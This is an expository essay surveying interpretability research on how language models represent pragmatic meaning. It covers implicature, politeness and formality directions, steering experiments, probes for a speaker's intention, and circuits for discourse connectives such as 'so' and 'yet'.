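If you ask a colleague whether she is coming to dinner and she answers "I have an exam tomorrow", you understand that she isn't coming. The philosopher Paul Grice called such an unstated meaning an implicature. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) summarises his theory that hearers assume speakers cooperate by following maxims of quantity, quality, relation and manner, which means that they say enough, say what they believe, stay relevant and speak clearly. The exam is relevant to the question only if it is a reason not to come, so the hearer infers that it is a reason.

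Requests can be indirect too. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) ranks four ways to get a window opened: "Open the window", "Can you open the window?", "I wish we had some fresh air" and "The air feels stuffy". A speech act is what a speaker does with a sentence, such as requesting or warning. Grammar does not determine the speech act. *DRInQ* (2026) notes that a question can serve to insult, warn or invite.

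Models do not always draw these inferences. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) found that they tend towards the literal reading when it makes enough sense by itself, and *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) found that larger models agreed more closely with human interpretations. A model may answer literally because it never inferred the intended meaning, or because it inferred the meaning but did not act on it. Distinguishing these cases requires examining the model's hidden states.

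### What a politeness direction could represent

A direction that separates polite from impolite text could represent polite words such as "please", a formal register (the style of an official letter rather than a chat), or how the speaker is treating this particular hearer. These often occur together in ordinary text, so researchers need pairs of sentences that differ in only one of them.

Two pairs of sentences can help distinguish a direction for "please" from a direction for formality. "Grab a chair, mate" and "Grab a chair please, mate" are both casual, but only the second contains "please". The second pair, "The meeting's off" and "We have cancelled the meeting", differs in formality without using any polite words. A direction for "please" should distinguish only the sentences about the chair, while a direction for formality should mainly distinguish those about the meeting.

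A direction in a model's activations that seems to represent politeness may track polite words or how the speaker treats the hearer. "Open the window" and "The air feels stuffy" both lack polite words, but the second is a hint that the hearer is free to ignore. Irony allows a stricter test because the wording can stay the same. "Thank you so much for your help" is sincere if the hearer has carried the boxes upstairs and a reproach if she has watched someone else do it. A direction for polite words should give the same reading in both cases.

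Formality and treatment of the hearer can vary separately. Korean verbs have two common polite styles, *haeyo* and *hapsyo*. Both are respectful to the hearer, but *hapsyo* is more formal, so switching between them changes mainly formality. Language models have difficulty with this distinction. When *LoCar* (2026) used models to judge Korean honorifics, they agreed with people 69% of the time, and adding a simple check of the verb endings raised this to 94%. In French, the social distance can change while the wording stays the same. "Pouvez-vous fermer la fenêtre ?" ("Can you close the window?") can address one stranger or two friends, because "vous" is both the formal and the plural "you".

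Honorifics can also show respect for someone other than the hearer. For Japanese and Korean, *Politeness Stereotypes and Attack Vectors* (2023) lists politeness, formality and respect for the subject of the sentence separately. A Korean speaker can tell a friend that the teacher has arrived, using an honorific verb for the teacher and a casual ending for the friend. A direction that responds to any honorific would not distinguish respect for the subject from politeness to the hearer.

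### A politeness classifier from 2016

*Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension* (2016) was an early attempt to find politeness inside a network. Aubakirova and Bansal trained a small network to detect politeness, using requests from Wikipedia labelled polite or impolite. Each unit in the network scores every run of three, four or five words and keeps the highest score. The researchers then read the requests that activated each unit most.

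Some of the network's units matched strategies that linguists had already described, such as thanks, greetings, compliments, and modal questions ("could you", "would you"). A unit for these questions also responded to "do you mind" and to "can you" with a later "please". Other units suggested two new markers of impoliteness, indefinite pronouns ("am i missing something here?") and emphatic punctuation ("now???"). Adding both markers to an older classifier with hand-designed features, and removing its features for other pronouns, raised accuracy from 82.6% to 83.8%. The additions and the removal each accounted for about half of the gain. The network reached 85.8%.

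The network's accuracy fell to 66.4% on requests from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, barely above the 64.6% from counting words. People had scored about 81% on an earlier version of that task. Much of what the network had learned was therefore specific to how Wikipedia users write. The network was trained on politeness labels, so its units unsurprisingly responded to politeness. This doesn't show whether a model that learns only to predict text develops anything similar.

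### Slang and formality in nine languages

Current research has made more progress on formality than on politeness. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, looked for SAE latents that respond to informal language in Gemma-2-9B-IT, a chat model from 2024. They collected English, Hebrew and Russian sentences in which the same word is either literal or slang, such as "sick" meaning ill and "sick" meaning excellent. For each latent, they calculated

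Δ = P(active | slang) − P(active | literal)

at the tokens of that word, and listed the 100 latents with the highest Δ in each language. Ten latents at layer 20 appeared on all three lists. When they shuffled the labels 10,000 times, the average was 0.74 and the maximum was 7. Most of the listed latents belonged to only one language, so the shared group is a small part of how the model distinguishes slang.

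They then averaged the directions of the ten shared latents and added the result while the model completed sentences in nine languages. GPT-4o-mini rated each completion from 0 (informal) to 1 (formal). In the six languages not used to find the latents, including Japanese, Thai and Amharic, the average rating fell from 0.55 at the most formal setting to 0.25 at the most informal. The model used Russian slang in Russian and Hebrew slang in Hebrew instead of translating English expressions, although about 10% of completions switched language, mostly to English.

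The slang meanings of "sick" and "fire" are also praise, so a latent for enthusiasm could have passed the selection. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that the slang and literal sentences can differ in meaning and emotion, and that slang is not the same as informal register. In one example, the model with formal steering continued "Yo, that party was" with "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people", which is still positive but no longer casual. This suggests that enthusiasm is not the whole explanation. The ratings are also uncertain, since GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated at only 0.62 with people's scores in the four languages checked.

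Formality differs from politeness, since a casual message to a friend can be polite. Honorifics are more closely tied to politeness, but there is less evidence on how models represent them. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe could detect honorific register in a Japanese-English model with 1.5 billion parameters before the model had seen the reply. When the probe could also use the reply, it identified honorifics perfectly by layer 3 and indirect refusals by layer 1. It probably succeeded this early because it could rely on the reply's wording, and the paper treats these scores with caution. In the smaller Llama model that Andrylie and colleagues examined, the automatic descriptions of Korean latents mention polite verb endings from around layer 9 and honorifics at layer 10. Neither result shows that a model uses these representations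 to choose the right form for the person it is addressing.

### Praise and blame in different tones

A direction for one property may also work differently when the tone or audience changes. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied this for sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative) in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*. They used GPT-4o to write 3,536 texts about 221 events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation. The texts give each event a good and a bad outcome, and they vary across four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and four audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers).

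For each event and tone or audience, they subtracted the hidden state of the negative text from that of the positive one, then averaged the differences to get a shared sentiment direction. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, this direction was almost parallel to the average difference for new events, with median cosines of 0.95 to 0.98, but it captured only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical single difference.

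These results are compatible because averaging cancels whatever varies between texts. Suppose two differences are (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their average, (1, 0), lies along the shared direction, but that direction accounts for only 1/5 of each difference's squared length. Removing it leaves 89% of the length, or √(4/5). In the models, 83% to 91% of the length remained.

Much of the remainder could come from the details of each event and its wording, so Du and colleagues tested whether it also depended on tone and audience. A simple classifier identified both from the remainder 5 to 36 percentage points more accurately than it did with shuffled labels. Removing the three dimensions that best captured tone roughly halved their measures of tone, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. These tests examined the models' hidden states rather than the text they write.

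For Llama, they also steered the output by asking for a sentence in one tone and adding a direction for another, with the direction's sentiment component removed. GPT-4o judged the steered sentence closer to the target tone in 564 of 608 comparisons, and 150 of 152 steered sentences kept the requested sentiment. The added vector is large, about 78% as long as the state itself for a Llama model with 4,096 entries per state. The formality direction was learned from GPT-4o's texts, but it also picked out the more formal sentence in 18 of 20 pairs by a human writer, which suggests that it reflects more than how GPT-4o imitates formality.

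Audience is closer to Brown and Levinson's concern with the hearer. Steering from a specialist audience towards children worked better than steering in a random direction in 19 of 20 comparisons, although five of the 20 outputs contained errors of form. But text for children has shorter words and simpler sentences, so the direction may represent simple language rather than a young hearer.

### One message, two intentions

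*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, controlled for wording more strictly. In each test, someone shows a model something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and says that it works now. Each test has two versions that end with this same message, but the sentence before it shows either that the sender is proud of the work or that they want blunt criticism. Kwon used a linear probe to identify the sender's intention from the model's hidden state just before the reply. Kwon wrote each intention in eight ways and always tested the probe on wordings left out of its training. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's accuracy was 74% at layer 6 and 100% at layer 24, compared with 48% for a classifier that used only the words.

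The proud sender says almost directly what they want, so Kwon also tried contexts that only imply it. Someone whose birdhouse is a birthday present for their mother probably wants appreciation, while someone putting it in a portfolio probably wants scrutiny. Probes distinguished these intentions with 87% to 95% accuracy in six models, compared with 65% using words alone. The probes may have partly detected warmth, since a present is a warmer subject than a portfolio. When Kwon trained the probe on warm contexts and tested it on neutral ones, accuracy was 83% in Qwen but only 63% in Llama, compared with 50% for guessing.

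Qwen still offered unwanted feedback to 35% of the proud senders. Steering at layer 30 reduced this to 2%, so the model seems to have held information that it did not use in its reply. Only three of the six models showed a clear gap between the information they held and their replies. In two Qwen models, the same steering also cut feedback to people who had explicitly asked for criticism, from 77% to 7% in one and from 80% to 12% in the other. Kwon argues that the direction represents intention rather than feedback, because it is almost perpendicular to one that separates replies with and without feedback. But perpendicular directions can have the same effect on what a model writes, so the loss of requested feedback is stronger evidence about what the direction represents. A probe could also distinguish wanting support from wanting help, but steering between these intentions worked no better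 than steering along random directions.

Kwon failed to steer the replies with a difference in means at layer 24 but succeeded with the probe's direction at layer 30. For truthfulness and sentiment, however, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the best steering directions were closer to the difference in means than the best probes were. Intention may be an exception, or layer 24 may have been the wrong place to steer. Kwon changed the layer and the type of direction together, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

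The same design could be used to test politeness. "Could you close the window?" could follow a line that identifies the hearer as the speaker's employer, sister or a stranger, and "Thank you so much for your help" could follow a description of someone helping or failing to help. Kialy and colleagues, Du and colleagues, and Kwon did not test irony or differences in power. There seems to be no dedicated study of a politeness direction in a current model, apart from the latent that Jing and colleagues found in Llama's last layer, which may only make the word "please" more likely. It remains unknown whether models represent how a speaker treats a particular hearer separately from wording and formality.

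### Does a theory of human conversation apply?

In Grice's account, a hearer works out what a speaker intends by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, objects that such theories rest on assumptions about people that don't fit predictive systems well. A model can learn, without attributing an intention to anyone, that "I have an exam tomorrow" often follows an invitation and precedes disappointment. Researchers who use a probe to find "implicature" in a model might then be imposing a human category on something else.

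One reply, which Gvoždiak attributes to Reto Gubelmann, is that the norms of conversation leave traces in the text models learn from. For example, people who hear about the exam stop expecting the speaker at dinner, and what they write next reflects this. On this view, a researcher can use Grice's categories to predict which contexts a model should treat differently, without claiming that the model reasons like Grice's hearer.

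Gvoždiak prefers probabilistic pragmatics, which treats the choice of words as a problem of optimisation. Zhao and Hawkins describe models of this kind in which a speaker trades accuracy against the listener's feelings. Leaving out a further term for wanting to appear both kind and honest, the value of a remark is

value = a × information + b × kindness

where a and b are the weights the speaker gives to each goal. The table uses invented scores for three comments on a bad poem.

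| Comment | Information | Kindness | Value if a = 1, b = 0 | Value if a = 1, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was bad" | 3 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| "It wasn't terrible" | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| "It was good" | −3 | 3 | −3 | 0 |

After a bad performance, a speaker who cares only about information says "It was bad", and one who cares equally about kindness says "It wasn't terrible". On this account, a researcher should look inside the model for quantities that behave like the weights on information and kindness, rather than for politeness itself. Zhao and Hawkins's prompts would work well for this because they change the speaker's goal while keeping the performance the same, and several of the models they tested are open. So far, Zhao and Hawkins have compared only what the models write.

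## Causation, contrast and other discourse relations

"He was late because the moon was full" expresses a causal discourse relation between its two clauses, whether or not anyone believes that the moon delays people. This relation is distinct from knowledge of what causes what in the world, though readers can use that knowledge to infer a relation. In "The road was icy. She drove slowly", a reader who knows that ice makes roads slippery can work out the link although no word marks it. The causal relations expressed in ordinary text usually agree with world knowledge, so a model that handles causal sentences well may be relying on the discourse relation or on what it has learned about causes.

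Linguists have three main schemes for labelling discourse relations. The Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB) labels the link between two stretches of text and ties it to a connective such as "because", which is either already in the text or could be inserted by an annotator. Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) joins a whole text into a tree, in which most relations connect a central part with a supporting part. Segmented Discourse Representation Theory (SDRT) defines relations in formal logic and also covers conversation, with labels such as "correction" and "acknowledgement".

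*WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) uses invented things, such as wugs and daxes, to separate the meaning of connectives from knowledge of the world. From "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", a reader can infer that wugs are leafy vegetables. "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" supports the same inference, because "although" signals that the preference goes against an expectation, a relation linguists call concession.

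The group tested 17 open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on questions where guessing would score 50%. On causal connectives, 13 models beat guessing by at least five percentage points, but only one, which had extra training in step-by-step reasoning, scored above 75%. On concession, all 17 were at chance. Scores rose when real things replaced the invented ones, as in "Because I love fruits, I prefer mangos to kale", but this is weak evidence that a model has understood the connective, because it can know that mangos are fruits without reading the sentence. Larger and newer models may do better.

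Probes have found some information about discourse relations inside models. *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set* (Eichin, Liu et al., 2025) merged the labels of several schemes into 17 and probed 23 models on texts in 13 languages. The probes read attention weights instead of hidden states, using each attention head's highest weight within the first stretch of text, within the second, and between the two. The best probes reached about 58% accuracy, compared with 48% for an older system trained for the task. Middle layers generally worked best. Contrast was among the easiest relations to classify and explanation among the hardest. But a connective such as "but" makes a relation much easier to classify, so the probes may partly be detecting how models attend to these words.

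### Changing "so" to "but"

Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, intervened on a model instead. They gave it the start of a text and two possible continuations:

- "Bob is hungry, so" should lead to "he goes to the canteen".
- "Bob is hungry, but" should lead to "the canteen is closed".

Both continuations appear in the prompt, so only the connective determines which is right. The first continuation came from an annotated corpus, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the second to fit the new connective. The full collection has 27,754 such items.

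Miao and Kan looked for the circuit behind the model's choice. For this purpose, a model is a network whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge connects two nodes if the later one reads what the earlier one has written to the residual stream. A circuit is a small set of edges that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. The search has five steps:

1. Run the model on the "so" prompt and record the output z of every node.
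2. Run it on the "but" prompt, record the outputs again, and calculate how the preference between the two continuations would respond to a small change in each node's input.
3. For every edge from a node u to a later node v, estimate the effect of giving v the output that u had in the "so" run.
4. Average the estimates over 32 examples and rank the edges by absolute size.
5. Run the "but" prompt again with "so" activations on the highest-ranked edges, and check whether the model now chooses the canteen visit.

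The estimate in the third step is

g(u → v) ≈ (z_u(so) − z_u(but)) · ∇_v L

where L is the preference and ∇_v L is its gradient at the input of v. If the output of u changes by (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.5, 0.25), the estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.25 = 0.75. This shortcut, called edge attribution patching, made the search about a thousand times faster than patching every edge in turn. Like other single-gradient estimates, it can miss important components.

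To score a circuit, Miao and Kan used normalised faithfulness:

faithfulness = ΔL(patched) / ΔL(full)

ΔL is the model's raw score, or logit, for the continuation that fits "so" minus its logit for the other one. The denominator is ΔL when the whole model runs on the "so" prompt. On average, the right continuation's logit was higher by 7.07 on original prompts and by 6.59 on altered ones. An unpatched "but" prompt therefore starts at about −6.59 / 7.07, or −93%. To reach 90%, the patched edges have to raise ΔL from −6.59 to about 6.4.

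Across 13 PDTB relations, circuits of about 200 edges, or about 0.2% of the connections in GPT-2 medium, reached roughly 90% faithfulness. Random sets of edges had almost no effect until they contained about 1,000 edges. Miao and Kan also compared the discourse circuits with a circuit for completing sentences like "John and Mary went to a bar. Mary gave a beer to" with the right name, and its faithfulness levelled off at around 50%.

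The name circuit did well on the discourse tasks, even though it has nothing to do with discourse. Both kinds of task require the model to pick out something mentioned earlier and repeat it, so part of each discourse circuit probably does this too. For "and" and "in other words", the name circuit did about as well as the discourse circuits or better. The discourse circuits had the largest lead for contrast and causation, which makes those relations more promising places to look for processing specific to discourse.

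### What 90% faithfulness means

The circuits come from a model that Miao and Kan had trained on the task. After a first round of training on the prompt format alone, GPT-2 medium chose correctly on 46% of original prompts and 58% of altered ones. Further training on separate examples of the task raised both to 80%. The circuits may therefore partly reflect that training rather than how GPT-2 ordinarily processes connectives. A larger GPT-2 gave similar results, but only after the same training.

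A model could also get some answers right by learning to choose whichever continuation sounds less like GPT-4o-mini. This shortcut works after "and", "in short" and "while", which never occur as replacement connectives, so the right answer is always the continuation from the corpus. It doesn't work for "so", "because" or "however", which occur both as originals and as replacements. The shortcut could explain why accuracy was above 90% after "and", compared with about 80% for most relations. Miao and Kan's explanation, that simple continuation is the easiest relation, is also plausible.

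A circuit's score also depends on how researchers test it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, distinguish two tests. The first runs the original prompt and replaces everything outside the circuit, so information about the connective can travel only along the circuit's edges. The second runs the altered prompt and restores the original activations inside the circuit. Miao and Kan used the second, which is more lenient. The restored activations come from a complete run on the "so" prompt, so an edge late in the model can carry a result computed by nodes outside the circuit. Restoring the 200 edges is enough to change the model's choice, but those edges may not be able to compute the choice without the rest of the model.

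When Miller and colleagues retested the name circuit, which its discoverers had scored at 87%, some reasonable choices of method gave scores above 100% and others gave scores below zero. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so a circuit with a good average score can still fail on many of them.

### Transfer between annotation schemes

Miao and Kan next applied the PDTB circuits to texts that linguists had annotated under RST and SDRT. With about 200 edges, the PDTB circuits nearly matched circuits found on the new texts. They did worst on the SDRT texts, reaching only about 50% faithfulness with 100 edges. Those texts are chat between players of the board game Catan and include lines such as "yay!!!!!", which are rare in the newspaper text of the PDTB.

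This result connects the theories less than it seems to. To build the new prompts, Miao and Kan translated each RST or SDRT label into a PDTB label and used the connective that goes with it. Five of the 17 RST relations, including evidence, justification and motivation, became "reason", with the connective "because". The circuits therefore transferred to new kinds of text, but with the same connectives and prompt format. These prompts can't show whether the model treats evidence and motivation alike, because the translation gave both the same label and connective.

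The circuits also do not separate cleanly by relation. Any two of the 13 shared 80 to 120 of their top 200 edges, and the amount of overlap did not predict how well one circuit worked for another relation (r = −0.007). *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a possible explanation. Repeated searches for circuits on a single copying task, varying only how common the words were, found different sets of edges each time, but the edges found with one group of words also worked for the others. A smaller test on subject–verb agreement gave the same pattern. If several sets of edges can do the same job, a difference between the "so" circuit and the "however" circuit does not show that the model processes the two relations differently.

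Part of the task tests whether a model can distinguish cause from effect. Some items replace "so" with "because", and others do the reverse. "Bob is hungry, so" should be followed by an effect of the hunger, and "Bob is hungry because" by a cause. A model that detected only that the text was causal would fail on these items. However, the published scores for each relation average over five replacement connectives, so they do not show how well the circuits distinguish cause from effect.

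### "Able" or "unable"

*For What Reason?* (Bhattacharyya and Wein, 2026) studies causation and antithesis ("concession" in PDTB) in more detail, using models with no extra training for the task. The model fills a gap with "able" or "unable", as in "She broke the rules, so she was ___ to join the team." The right word depends on the connective, whether the verb is favourable, and whether the first clause contains "not".

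| First clause | "so she was ___ to join" | "yet she was ___ to join" |
|---|---|---|
| She followed the rules | able | unable |
| She did not follow the rules | unable | able |
| She broke the rules | unable | able |
| She did not break the rules | able | unable |

Neither "so" nor "yet" always goes with the same answer, so a model cannot get the whole table right from the connective alone. Bhattacharyya and Wein had ChatGPT write 130 pairs of sentences for training probes and 30 more for testing, and checked the test pairs by hand. Without examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an F1 score of 0.96 and Mistral-7B-Instruct had 0.80. Both are now old models. The prompts for the experiments on the models' internal states usually included four solved examples.

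Llama's score is surprising because Brubaker and colleagues found that a closely related Llama model performed at chance on concession. But the tasks differ. A model can choose between "able" and "unable" by combining a familiar clause with a connective, while to answer the wug questions it has to infer an unknown fact from the connective.

To find where the decision takes place, Bhattacharyya and Wein swapped activations between paired sentences and measured the normalised logit difference:

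NLD = (LD(patched) − LD(base)) / (LD(source) − LD(base))

LD is the logit for "able" minus the logit for "unable". The base is the sentence the model is processing, and the source is the sentence that supplies the replacement. Suppose LD is 4 for the base, "John studied hard, so he was", and −2 for the source, which has "yet" instead of "so". If a swap lowers the base's LD to 1, the NLD is (1 − 4) / (−2 − 4) = 0.5. An NLD of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means it had the same effect on LD as changing the base sentence to the source. In this example, "able" still has the higher logit at 0.5, and "unable" overtakes it only above 0.67.

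Swapping the hidden state at the connective in early to middle layers changed Llama's answer. This is unsurprising when the connectives differ, because replacing the vector for "so" with the vector for "yet" before the first layer is the same as changing the word in the prompt. Bhattacharyya and Wein report similar effects for pairs that differ in negation, which are more informative. "She broke the rules, yet" and "She did not break the rules, yet" end in the same word, so the hidden states at "yet" can differ only because of information that attention has moved there from the clause. By the middle layers, the state at "yet" therefore contains information about the clause before it, and the model uses that information.

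Swapping the whole hidden state at the last token of the prompt had little effect in the lower layers but reversed the answer at around layer 15 of 32. The information seems to pass from the connective to the end of the prompt at about that depth, much as grammatical number moves from a noun to its verb in BERT. Bhattacharyya and Wein add that swaps in higher layers cannot reverse the decision. That may be true of the output of a single attention layer, but it is not true of the whole hidden state, because the last token's state after the final layer alone determines the next word.

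Whatever the sentence, attention in layers 2, 3, 8, 10 and 12 pushed towards "unable", and attention in layers 6, 7, 15 and 22 mostly pushed towards "able". A push that is always in the same direction cannot help to tell causation from antithesis by its direction, although it may offset a general preference for one of the words. In layers 3 and 5, however, the size of the push separated sentences with a favourable verb and the answer "able" into two groups, those with "so" and those with "not" and "yet". These early layers therefore distinguish two constructions that lead to the same answer.

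### A causal relation, or a connective combined with sentiment?

A simple rule produces every answer in the table. If the first clause is favourable, taking "not" into account, the answer is "able" after "so" and "unable" after "yet". If it isn't favourable, the answers are reversed. A model could follow this rule without representing one event as the cause of another.

Probes fit this description. Around layer 10, they could read the sentiment of both the verb and the whole clause from attention heads at the connective. Bhattacharyya and Wein also trained linear probes to predict the answer itself, but the meaning of their success depends on the mix of sentences. The answer is "able" when "so" follows a favourable clause or "yet" follows an unfavourable one, and "unable" in the other two cases. No linear combination of connective and sentiment separates the two answers, so a linear probe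 can get all four cases right only where the model has already combined connective and clause. If every clause is favourable, the probe only has to distinguish "so" from "yet". Two heads in layer 3 gave nearly perfect predictions at the connective, which would be remarkable if the sentences covered all four cases but trivial if they had only favourable clauses.

The design therefore rules out the connective alone and the verb alone as explanations, but not a combination of the two. Sentences in which sentiment and causation predict different words would be a stricter test. "She won tickets to the final, so she was ___ to come to dinner" needs "unable", although winning tickets is good news. "Her flight was cancelled, so she was ___ to come to dinner" probably needs "able". A model using the sentiment rule would get both wrong.

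A second confound remains. Because "so" always marks causation in these sentences and "yet" always marks antithesis, any internal difference between the relations could be a difference between the two words. The same doubt applies to the causality latent that Jing and colleagues found in Llama. Implicit relations would help test this, because the model has to infer the link from the events. A hidden state that represents causation should be similar for "The road was icy. She drove slowly" and "The road was icy, so she drove slowly". It should also mark the ice as the cause in "She drove slowly because the road was icy", where the clauses are reversed.

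Miao and Kan tested sentence pairs without connectives, such as "Girls like math. Boys like sports", which a reader could take as a parallel or as a contrast. They replaced the activations in one circuit at a time with activations from an unrelated sentence, and measured how quickly the model's preference shifted towards that sentence as they disrupted more edges. Disrupting 50 edges of the contrast circuits had the full effect, compared with 100 for equivalence, while disrupting the circuit for "and" had little effect. They infer that the model tends to treat such pairs as contrasts. This is weak evidence that the contrast circuits respond to more than a connective, but some of their edges may matter for predicting any second sentence. Testing pairs that clearly involve no contrast would show whether they do.

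### Why a circuit is not a direction

A direction describes the content of a hidden state but does not show which components write or read it. A circuit describes a route through the model. The route may include the edge from the MLP in layer 20 to an attention head in layer 21, without specifying which part of the vector on that edge matters or what that part represents. Solinsky and Pakhomov's work on plural nouns described both the content and the route by following identifiable latents from one component to the next.

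Discourse relations may be better described as paths that information takes between clauses than as single directions, since a projection onto one direction cannot record which clause is the cause. Attention can keep the clauses at separate positions and combine their information when a prediction depends on the relation. A circuit would describe this movement of information even if no hidden state explicitly represented causation.

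The disadvantage is that researchers define a circuit by a task and a prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that different sentence templates for the same task activate different circuits. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. Bhattacharyya and Wein found more overlap between prompt formats. They used integrated gradients to list the 1,000 most important edges in each condition. The lists for prompts with and without solved examples shared 51% of their edges, but only 34% when the verbs were unfavourable. With the prompt format fixed, the lists for favourable and unfavourable verbs shared 61% to 79%. Changing the prompt format thus altered the list more than changing the verb did.

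Some of this variation comes from the search itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) notes that averaging over a limited set of examples and then keeping only the top edges turns small fluctuations into different circuits, whatever the scoring method. Bayat Makou and colleagues' result is reassuring, since different edges may perform the same function, but they varied the words and not the template. For causation, the natural check is to find a circuit with "Bob is hungry, so" and test it on the "able" and "unable" sentences. If it worked there, the circuit would not be specific to one prompt, though it could still be specific to the word "so".
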